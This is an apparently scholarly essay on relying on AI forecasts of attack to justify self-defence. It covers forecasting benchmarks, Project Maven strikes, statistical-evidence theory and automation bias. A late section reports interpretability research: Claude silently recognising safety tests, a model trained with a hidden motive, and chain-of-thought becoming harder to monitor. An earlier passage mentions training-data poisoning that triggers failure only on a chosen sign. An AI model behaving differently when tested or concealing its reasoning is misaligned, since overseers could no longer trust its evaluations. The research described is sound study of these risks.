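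Even a well-tested model can fail when conditions no longer match its training data. If B buys missiles that its crews can launch without days of visible preparation, the model will miss attacks it would once have caught, and A may not find out until a missile lands. Retraining would help, but someone first has to notice the change and find examples of the new pattern.

Old data can cause harm even when the software works as intended. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. It is unclear whether AI played a role, but any model that relied on those maps would have started from the same error.

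An adversary can also create the mismatch deliberately. Before Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973, it held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli analysts mistook the final build-up for another exercise. A model trained on data from the previous months might well have made the same mistake, because the earlier build-ups in that data had not led to an attack.

Deeks and colleagues expected that states and armed groups would use machine learning to forge messages, such as a video of a commander ordering an attack. They also cite a study that used machine learning to detect changes in state-controlled news coverage in authoritarian countries before armed conflicts. These changes could be a useful warning sign, but a government can change the tone of the newspapers it controls whenever it likes.

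Deception can hide an attack or create false signs of one. If B hides its preparations well enough to halve the model's detection rate to 45 percent, an alarm means only a 1.8 percent chance of attack, and the chance of an attack in a week without an alarm rises from about 0.02 to 0.12 percent. False reports planted in data that several of A's systems share would produce the kind of shared error in the table above.

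A cannot measure this risk by testing the model on ordinary weeks. The 5 percent false-alarm rate describes weeks in which nobody was trying to fool the model, and a deceiver would pick the week that mattered most. Someone who slipped examples into the training data could do more damage, because the model might then behave normally in every test and fail only when a sign chosen by that person appeared.

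### Systems that forecast conflict

Researchers have forecast political violence with statistical models for years. One of the best-known systems is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a competition in which 13 teams entered 24 models to forecast deaths in armed conflict. Each model had to give a range of possible death counts with probabilities attached, which was new to the field. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), the teams had to forecast deaths in each country and month from July 2024 to June 2025 before the outcomes were known. This is the right design for a test because no model could have learned the answers in training.

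Forecasts like these can depend heavily on recent violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with a rival model, ShapeFinder, along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares of the map, and ShapeFinder predicted this for 8 squares. The actual number of such squares was 7. The VIEWS forecast looked much like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. This is one example, which the paper uses to make a point, but it suggests a weakness that would matter for wars between states. Recent violence is a good guide to where a civil war will continue, but wars between states often begin on borders with no recent deaths.

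The US Army's Raven Sentry model, which intelligence officers began to develop in 2019, estimated the risk of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres in Afghanistan. It used unclassified data such as weather, past attacks, news reports and commercial satellite images. Colonel Thomas Spahr reported in an Army journal in 2024 that by October 2020 the model was about 70 percent accurate, similar to human analysts, and much faster. According to The Economist, this meant that when the model put the risk of an attack at 80 to 90 percent, its highest band, an attack followed 70 percent of the time. On that reading, the model was useful but somewhat overconfident, and the figure does not measure how many attacks came without a warning.

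Raven Sentry had advantages that a model of an interstate war would lack. Afghan insurgents attacked often, so the base rate was high and the developers soon found out whether a warning had been right. The attacks also followed patterns that software could detect, such as being more common on dark nights and in mild weather. A model of State B, which attacks once in ten years, would have few patterns to learn from and almost no feedback.

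Language models can do badly even on conflicts with plenty of data. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether deaths in a country would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level in a given 30-day period. The models received only the country's name and the dates. Violence escalated in 132 of the 660 cases, which came from 22 countries.

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language media coverage relative to their level of violence, such as Myanmar and Somalia. Only 53 were right. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. In effect, each model gave a fixed answer for many of the countries.

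Nemkova also tested a simple regression that used eleven figures about recent violence but not the country's identity. It scored 0.402 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching escalations and avoiding false alarms, against 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o. Answering yes every time would also have scored 0.333. In the four countries where GPT-4o missed every escalation, the regression caught all five but raised 17 false alarms. When Nemkova gave the language models recent counts of violent events, their scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168.

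The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because the regression had death figures and the language models received only event counts. Both models are also old by now, and Nemkova did not test fine-tuned or reasoning models. The result is still a good reason to compare any new system with a simple formula before trusting it.

### Language models against the best human forecasters

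AI has improved quickly at forecasting general questions. ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases such as ACLED, which records political violence. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead and that GPT-4.5 was the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

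Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems had caught up with a fixed record. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm and has an interest in the outcome, but the point is fair. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, trailing the professionals by about 12 points.

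Leading AI systems can therefore forecast about as well as very good human forecasters across a mix of questions. But these contests are of limited use to a government worried about its neighbour, because they need many questions that resolve soon, and very few of those concern an outbreak of war between two particular states. A forecaster could get all of those few wrong without falling far in the rankings.

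Models have done less well at judging their own uncertainty. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested this with 300 prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, not far below the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 percent, while superforecasters typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions. The gap in calibration was more serious, with superforecasters' stated probabilities typically off by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points and the models' off by considerably more. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and newer models may do better. But if a model is a decent forecaster and a poor judge of its own confidence, its claim that an attack is more likely than last month may deserve more trust than its estimate that the chance is 80 percent.

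### Early Maven strikes in Somalia

Tests on past data or contest questions cannot show how a system performs when soldiers use it. In November 2026 Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), one of the few attempts to examine results in the field. It looks at Somalia, where the US military introduced Project Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The models' first training data had included thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

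Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version of the study in The Intercept, reports that Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five, so the increase in deaths was not only a result of more strikes.

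The study does not show that Maven caused this. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed a rule that commanders had to be nearly certain of hitting the target and sparing civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths even without Maven. The list of strikes that used Maven is classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with other strikes.

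Palantir replied that its technology was critical to avoiding wars and protecting civilians during them. The Intercept article included no response from the Pentagon. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concluded that there was no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a weaker claim than that Maven made things worse.

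According to Bot Mutiny, Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain, and sometimes below 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, and the technology has had years to improve, but they show how far performance can drop when the surroundings change.

During the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, and the error was treating it as a threat. A state could make the same error by mistaking an adversary's capability for intent.

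Field evidence of this kind will remain limited unless armed forces keep better records. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported that an American military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI. Without a record of when a model contributed to a decision, even its owner cannot calculate its error rate.

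### The eve of the war on Iran

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test on a war between states. It covers the opening of the 2026 war, with 42 questions about what would happen next, set at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. For each question, the models were given only news articles published before that moment. They could not simply remember the outcome, because the war began after their training had ended.

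On 27 February, the day before the strikes, the models' estimates generally had the crisis moving towards open conflict, but differed on whether the United States might rely on sanctions and diplomacy instead. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports that the Omani mediators saw "significant progress" in the talks, and treated the American build-up mainly as a bargaining tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put a much lower chance on diplomacy, on the grounds that the deployment had become too large to reverse without a loss of credibility.

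Li and colleagues call the reports of progress a diplomatic smokescreen. The mediators may have been sincere, but the reports would have had the same effect on an Iranian official who relied on one of the two more optimistic models. The articles that misled those models were ordinary news, not forgeries, and may have been accurate about the talks.

The exercise shows that language models can reason sensibly about a crisis between states from public news. It does not measure how often they would be right, and Li and colleagues say they did not intend it as a benchmark. They also chose their questions from a crisis that had already become a war, so a model that predicted war in every crisis would have done well on the first day. Only crises that ended without war could show how many false alarms such a model would raise.

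## Whether a probability can count as proof

Suppose state A solved all of these problems and had a well-calibrated model that put the chance of an attack at 80 percent. Lawyers would still disagree about whether 80 percent was high enough. Some would also deny that a probability, however high, can prove anything about one particular state.

### Putting numbers on legal standards

Courts express standards of proof in words, and the ICJ has never attached a percentage to any of them. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the percentages that 124 American judges, almost all from state trial courts, gave in a questionnaire at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. On average, they put clear and convincing evidence, which American courts require before they end a parent's rights over a child, at 73 percent.

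American intelligence agencies have an official scale for turning probabilities into words, set out in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts must choose from seven bands, which run from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). The table shows where the judges' averages fall on that scale.

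| Legal standard | Judges' average | Standard deviation, in points | ICD 203 term for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion, for a brief police stop | 42 percent | 22.5 | Unlikely |
| Probable cause, for an arrest or search | 50 percent | 16.6 | Roughly even chance |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54 percent | 5.4 | Roughly even chance |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73 percent | 10.6 | Likely |
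| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90 percent | 7.0 | Very likely |

An 80 percent forecast would meet the average judge's threshold for clear and convincing evidence, but judges' answers varied, and some would have required more. The ICD 203 bands are too wide to show which standard a forecast meets. "Likely" covers 55 to 80 percent, so a government that told the Security Council an attack was likely might have evidence that barely reached a preponderance, or evidence above the average threshold for clear and convincing.

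The looser standard is harder to express as a probability. Just Security compared a "reasonable and objective basis" with the tests American police must meet before an arrest or search, and the judges put those tests at 50 percent or lower. If the comparison is right, a government could meet the standard with a forecast that an attack was less likely than not. But Bethlehem's footnote requires a high degree of confidence, which suggests that such a forecast would not be enough.

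The probability that judges equate with proof beyond reasonable doubt has changed little in decades. A 1971 survey of judges found about 89 percent, and McCauliff found 90 percent among federal judges in 1982. But none of these surveys covered an international court, and the ICJ's word "conclusive" suggests a threshold above 73 percent.

Judges also disagree about whether such numbers belong in court. In 2004 an appeal court in Washington, D.C., overturned a finding that a juvenile had committed a robbery, because the only evidence came from a victim who rated her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. The court cited the 1971 survey to show that very few judges would convict at 80 percent. A dissenting judge called trying to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". An experiment with mock jurors suggests that numbers can still be useful. Rewording the legal definition of the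 standard made no difference to the verdicts, but when researchers stated the standard as 51, 71 or 91 percent, higher figures led to more acquittals.

### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from analysts' confidence in the basis for their judgment. Confidence depends on the logic of the assessment, the amount and quality of source material, and how well the analysts understand the subject. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

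An observer might give a 50 percent chance both to a coin landing heads and to the government winning an election in a country they know nothing about. One opinion poll would change the election estimate, while no amount of research would change the coin estimate.

Likelihood and confidence are still related. NIU (2024), a paper that the US National Intelligence University prepared in 2019, gives the example of analysts who write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgment. The paper calls the pairing nonsensical, presumably because analysts with weak evidence should not be almost certain. It also criticizes ICD 203 for not defining confidence levels, which left each agency to choose its own criteria.

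A model's forecast usually contains only a likelihood. Confidence in that likelihood also matters for necessity, because it indicates how much the estimate might change if the government waited. A government could argue that a separate confidence level adds nothing, since an accurate likelihood already allows for weak evidence, but two forecasts with the same likelihood can differ in how much new evidence might change them. Suppose State A's 80 percent forecast rests on one informant, whom its officers can question tomorrow. If he turns out to be lying, the forecast might fall to 5 percent, so A has a strong reason to wait a day. An 80 percent forecast based on months of intercepted messages would probably still be near 80 percent tomorrow.

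*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) proposes that analysts start with the base rate and then form their own judgment of the case. The more confident they are in that judgment, the further they may move from the base rate. Policymakers then receive a single probability. Jackisch works at the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The proposal would suit a president better than a court, because 40 percent could mean good evidence of a moderate danger or poor evidence of a very likely attack, and a judge would need to know which.

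### Why 99 percent can seem too little

Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about cases in which liability is very probable but the evidence still seems inadequate. In the gatecrasher case, a thousand people attend a stadium event, but only ten have bought tickets. The organisers sue John, and their only evidence about him is that he was there. The chance that he got in without paying is 99 percent, well above the average figure judges gave for proof beyond reasonable doubt, yet most people would refuse to hold him liable.

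In the prison-yard case, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other one hides. The only witness is too far away to recognise anyone. Each prisoner is 96 percent likely to be a killer, but a court that convicted all 25 would knowingly convict an innocent man. If it convicted only one, all its evidence against him would apply equally to the man who hid.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of a bus accident. In one, an eyewitness who is right 70 percent of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but Blue Bus owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts will normally accept the witness and refuse to rely on the market share, even though the chance of a mistake is the same in both, so the size of the probability does not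 explain the difference.

The ICJ has been similarly reluctant. In *Oil Platforms*, proof that Iran had mined other places did not persuade it that Iran had laid the mine that hit the *Samuel B. Roberts*.

### What might be missing

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that people want evidence with a causal connection to the event. If a witness reports that a red cab caused an accident, the cab's being red would explain why it looked red. Evidence can also describe a possible cause of the event. If the Red Cab company gave its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain why one of its cabs crashed. The fact that six in ten cabs in town are red does not help explain the accident. A court that relied on it would be right only by luck, and Thomson sympathised with the view that it is unjust to hold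 someone liable on that basis.

Thomson accepted some statistical evidence. For example, if a company's workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

Enoch and colleagues call a finding "sensitive" if the court would probably not have made it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would probably not have identified it as a Blue Bus vehicle, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. A court that relied on market share would have blamed Blue Bus anyway, because the company would still have owned 70 percent of the buses.

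The philosopher Martin Smith argues that evidence gives a belief "normic support" when an error would call for an explanation, and that such a belief can be justified even if a more probable one is not. If the eyewitness was wrong, there should be an explanation, such as bad light or a lie, but nobody needs one if the market share pointed to the wrong company, because everyone knew this would happen about three times in ten. Enoch and colleagues, who summarise his view, object that it is just as mysterious which mistakes call for an explanation.

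The standard reply to all three accounts is that eyewitness testimony is statistical evidence too. Of every hundred buses the witness identifies as Blue Bus vehicles, about thirty belong to someone else. If accurate probabilities are all that any evidence provides, a court that ignores some of them will make more mistakes. Thomson accepted that trust in a witness may ultimately rest on statistics. But those statistics support the claim that the colour of the cab in her example caused the witness's report, while the company's share of the cabs does not support a similar causal claim about the accident.

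Enoch and colleagues largely accept the reply where the law is concerned. They ask whether parents would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on evidence of the right philosophical kind or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the less accurate system would be a kind of fetishism, and they return to the charge of "knowledge-fetishism" in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, also doubts that philosophical objections unrelated to accuracy straightforwardly show that statistics are not enough.

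They defend the law's suspicion of statistical evidence on practical grounds instead. If 98 percent of the crowd got in without paying, and the court will convict on that figure alone, John gains nothing by buying a ticket. The threat of punishment can influence him only if the verdict depends on what he does.

### A profile and a fuelled missile

Suppose that A has two models, and each accurately estimates a 90 percent chance that B will attack. The profile model compares B with past states that had a similar government, a border dispute and a growing army, 90 percent of which attacked. The imagery model detects crews fuelling B's missiles, which was followed by an attack in 90 percent of past cases.

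The profile forecast resembles the Blue Bus Company's market share. If B's leaders had decided against war, B would still have the same government, border and army, and the forecast would still be 90 percent. The fuelling is causally connected to the attack, because an order to attack would explain the fuelling, and fuelling is a step towards a launch. If B had no plan to attack, the missiles would probably be empty. The ICJ's inferences in Corfu Channel were also causal, since Albania's knowledge of the mines would explain why it never complained about them.

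Evidence about a particular event can still be bad. If B fuels its missiles for an exercise every month, they might well be fuelled whether or not it planned to attack. Curveball's false story looked like the kind of evidence that the statistics don't provide, because he claimed to be an eyewitness. The American belief in Iraq's weapons also failed the sensitivity test. Iraq had no stockpile, but analysts believed it did, partly because they treated empty sites as a sign of concealment.

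The profile forecast has another weakness. B belongs to many groups of states, and the probability depends largely on which group someone chooses. For example, states with a similar government and border may have attacked 90 percent of the time, while states with similar alliances attacked 20 percent of the time.

Most real models would combine both kinds of evidence. To find out how much each contributes, A could rerun the model with images from a quiet week. If the forecast dropped from 90 to 15 percent, it depended mainly on what B's crews were doing. If it dropped only to 85 percent, A would have little more than a profile. The rerun would test only the model, so A would still need to find out how often B's crews fuel missiles when no attack is planned.

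The argument about John's ticket also applies to states. If state A attacks any state that fits a profile, state B, which fits it, cannot protect itself by cancelling an attack or by never planning one, so it has more reason to strike first. If A acts only on evidence such as missile fuelling, B can avoid a war by not fuelling its missiles.

### Blame and prevention

Gatecrashers and prisoners are on trial for something that has already happened, while a government that fears an attack wants to prevent one. People often rely on bare statistics to prevent harm, as when they avoid a deli with a poor food safety record without proof that a particular sandwich is bad. Enoch and colleagues suggest that some precautions against harm may not raise the suspicion about statistical evidence. On this view, the two 90 percent forecasts are equally good reasons to act, because A's cities are in equal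 danger in both cases. Self-defence is also not meant as punishment, since international law prohibits reprisals.

But a person who avoids a sandwich bears the consequences of being wrong, while people in B would suffer most of the harm from a mistaken strike. Suppose prison guards learn that 24 of their 25 prisoners plan to attack them tonight. They may lock all 25 in their cells, but few people would let them shoot one man in his bunk because he is 96 percent likely to be involved. Shooting him would seem wrong even though it was meant to prevent harm. A state that claims self-defence also accuses its target of an attack, so the claim involves blame as well as prevention.

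Thomson's account could support either side. She thought people need to be surer of a causal connection when the harm of wrongly relying on a claim far exceeds the harm of wrongly ignoring it. This favours caution about using force if the feared attack is a border raid, but it supports the sliding scale if the attack would destroy A's cities.

The objection to bare statistics seems stronger when the response is bombing. Defenders of statistics can fairly answer that shooting the prisoner seems wrong only because the guards could lock him up instead, but A usually has alternatives too when it has only a profile. A profile may show that states like B tend to attack, but not that B will attack this week, so A cannot use it to prove that an attack is imminent or that there is no time for alternatives. Evidence that time has run out, such as fuelled missiles or an order to fire, nearly always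 concerns one particular attack. The profile would still be a good reason for A to send an envoy and point its satellites at B's launch sites.

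## Whether an assessment that cannot be explained can be relied on

To tell a forecast based on fuelled missiles from one based on a profile, somebody has to find out what information the model used. For many AI systems, nobody can find this out completely. In other cases the government knows but will not say, and that problem needs a different remedy.

### What is hidden, and from whom

Someone given a forecast of 80 percent may not know what data it rests on, how the model reached it, or that a model was used at all. The data are the reports and images that analysts fed into the model that day and the far larger body of material it learned from. Opacity, strictly speaking, is only the second problem, in which people can see the input and the output but cannot tell from the model's workings why one led to the other. The government may also keep all three secret.

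| | The data | The model's reasoning | State secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Sees the day's reports, but often not the original sources or the training material | Cannot see it, but can rerun the model | Matters only where an ally or another agency withholds something |
| Leader | Usually sees a summary | Cannot see it, and has little time to ask | Can lift it |
| Security Council | Sees what the state chooses to show | Can neither see it nor test it | Has no way round it |
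| Court | Can request records but cannot force a state to produce them | Could have experts rerun the model, if the state kept a copy | Can find that the state has not proved its case |

A court might understand the forecast better than the president who acted on it, because the court would have years to study it and could appoint experts. The analyst is best placed to check the forecast beforehand, but may have no say in the decision.

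### When a state cannot give its reasons

Deeks and colleagues pointed out that with machine learning a state might be willing to explain its reasons and still be unable to, whereas a government that keeps its reasons secret usually does so by choice. Most current AI runs on neural networks, which learn during training how much weight to give each part of their input. The designers may know that a model received troop movements, informants' reports and social media chatter without knowing which of these produced the warning. The model may also have relied on something nobody had thought of.

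Allies, the Security Council, the public and occasionally the ICJ will ask a state why it used force, and none of them will accept the answer "We went to war because the computer told us to". Deeks and colleagues think openness also helps a state that has a good case. They cite Israel's strike on the al-Kibar facility in Syria, where information about the grounds for the attack helped persuade other governments that it was legitimate.

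They also think a state might explain its decisions better than states do now if it built a model that lists the grounds for its assessments. They think threat assessment is one of the easier places to do this. If a system reports only that "an anticipated attack is estimated at 90%", leaders may act on a number they do not understand. It could instead report that it relied on satellite images of troop movements, a build-up of weapons and the other state's behaviour in similar crises. Leaders could then add what they know and notice what the model lacked, such as a private message from the other side's foreign minister.

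A list of grounds does not amount to an explanation. Deeks and colleagues accept that a model's inputs may be too numerous, and their interactions too complex, for anyone to follow. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a government that says its model is opaque is unable to explain it or unwilling to.

Roscini comes close to treating an explanation as a legal requirement. In Roscini's view, a system that gives only a 90 percent likelihood of attack would arguably be insufficient, and it would at least have to indicate the grounds for its conclusion. Roscini cites Deeks and colleagues for this, so the two articles do not support it independently, and neither bases it on a treaty or a court judgment. Roscini also thinks a "black box", whose decisions are hard to review, is at odds with the ICJ's "strict and objective" test of necessity.

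That last step is open to doubt. Under an objective test, the question is whether force was necessary, and a state could answer it correctly using a method that nobody understands. Nothing in Oil Platforms suggests that a justified strike becomes unlawful because of how the government decided on it. Opacity is a problem when the state has to prove its case, because a court would probably give an unexplained figure as little weight as witnesses' opinions received in the Nicaragua case. Roscini's minimum therefore makes most sense as a rule about evidence.

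Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that opacity legally blocks the use of AI in some mortgage assessments, because domestic law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. International law has no such rule for a state that goes to war.

### The case for relying on it anyway

Human judgment is opaque too. An experienced analyst may sense that something is wrong without being able to say why. In 2026 the White House explained a war partly by "the president's feeling, based on fact". A clear explanation can also be wrong, as when the CIA gave detailed reasons for believing that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges.

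But because the CIA had given reasons, the Department of Energy could answer them. A critic could not do the same with an unexplained figure of 80 percent. Renic (2026) makes a similar comparison in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*. Renic concedes that people have a dismal record in deciding on war, which they have started out of revenge, fear and frustration as well as miscalculation, but argues that AI systems may in some instances be just as unreliable and that their errors are harder to locate and correct.

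Test results can sometimes substitute for an explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands because trials have shown that they help. Deeks and colleagues consider a similar approach for automated defences, in which a state might accept that it cannot predict each step a system will take if it is confident the system will stay within the law. They acknowledge that this sacrifices much of the transparency they want.

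Wars between states are so rare that forecasts of war have no track record. The parts of a forecast are easier to test. Engineers can check a model that labels missile launchers against thousands of images, and a government could reasonably rely on it to identify a launcher without knowing how it does so. The government could not rely on the model in the same way to predict that the launcher is about to fire.

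The best reply to the critics is that the explanation often does not matter. If a model searches 10,000 intercepted messages and picks out an order to attack, officers can read the order and judge it themselves without knowing how the model found it.

### What engineers can explain in 2026

The simplest way to learn a model's reasons is to read its chain of thought, the steps of reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes et al., 2025) describes this text as a rare chance to catch a model that intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile. The same text could help an intelligence analyst if it matches what produces the answer.

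A model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer. Researchers can now compare that reasoning with the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and a second copy tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild them must contain much of the same information.

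Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's activations on its model Claude during safety tests. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, the descriptions showed signs 16 percent of the time that Claude had recognised the situation as a test, although it never wrote this down. The rate was 26 percent on a set of standard coding problems and less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users. A model's written reasoning can therefore leave out information present in its activations. This weakens the argument for relying on a model because of its test record, since a model that distinguishes tests from real use might perform differently in a real crisis, though the figures do not show that the omission changed any answer.

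The tool has serious limits. Anthropic reports that it sometimes invents details, which are easy to catch when they concern a document but much harder to catch when they concern the model's reasoning. It is also too expensive to run over every part of a long text. In one trial, Anthropic trained a small model to have a hidden motive and set automated auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the tool and less than 3 percent without it. Even with the tool, an auditor looking for a hidden tendency to overpredict war would probably miss it.

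Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the paper behind the tool, that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful. They found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, and they checked their main findings by other methods.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, shows why such checks are needed. The training normally begins with Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Researchers replaced those guesses with entirely implausible statements and trained the tool on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It rebuilt the numbers nearly as well as the normal version, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. A high score for rebuilding the numbers is therefore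 no evidence that the sentences are true. The tool did better with milder changes, such as irrelevant statements, and larger models may behave differently.

Two leading laboratories have scaled back their attempts to explain models completely. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. Anthropic's team does not yet consider its tools for translating activations into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

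Lindsey also reports that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier versions without writing out its steps, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring methods are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well. If a government were asked in court why a leading model had put the chance of attack at 80 percent and not 60, it could not currently give a full answer.

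Some of this depends on developers' choices. Korbak and colleagues ask them to consider how each decision affects monitoring, and Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that scrutiny must not be sacrificed for more capable AI. A defence ministry buying a model could accept a slightly weaker one whose reasoning its analysts can read.

Analysts can also rerun the model without a piece of evidence to see how much the forecast depended on it, regardless of the model's written reasoning. The method can mislead when the evidence overlaps. If two reports repeat the same rumour, removing either one may leave the forecast unchanged, and both will look unimportant. Analysts would have to remove them together, but they would think to do so only if they already knew that the reports shared a source.

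### How people treat advice from a machine

An explanation helps only if leaders are willing to question the model. People often defer to automated advice even against their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias. Deeks and colleagues expect it to be stronger in decisions about force, because an official who wrongly overrules a warning may let an attack on the country succeed. Roscini fears that the volume of data and the lack of time will turn the human decision-maker into a "rubber stamp". Chaining several models makes the problem worse, since a small bias in the first can distort everything that reaches the leader.

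Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report the most direct test on future officers in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that used the same experiment.

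Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

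| In the easier rounds with an AI adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| The same, as a share of rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The second row is the better guide to how often bad advice misleads people. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores. The adjustment matters because the cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing.

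Kahn and colleagues read the last row as evidence that both groups often rejected good advice. The figures probably overstate this. The number of rounds is about what we would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with an AI adviser, including those in which the participant already agreed with the AI. A participant who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

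The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues reasonably see this as sound judgment, but the description was worthless in the experiment because chance decided whether either kind of adviser was right. Officers trained to trust tested systems are therefore vulnerable to unfounded claims that a system has been tested.

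The study's two surveys were three years apart, the cadets volunteered, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training caused the difference. In the easier rounds, participants could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture, whereas a president may have days to think but has no picture that shows whether another government will attack. The experiment also did not cover people who relax because a system has raised no alarm, which may be the greater danger in early warning.

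Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people wrongly deferred to a system more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better model could therefore make its users less watchful. Distrust can also be deadly. The crew of the *Vincennes* rejected their computer system's correct identification of the Iranian airliner as civilian before shooting it down.

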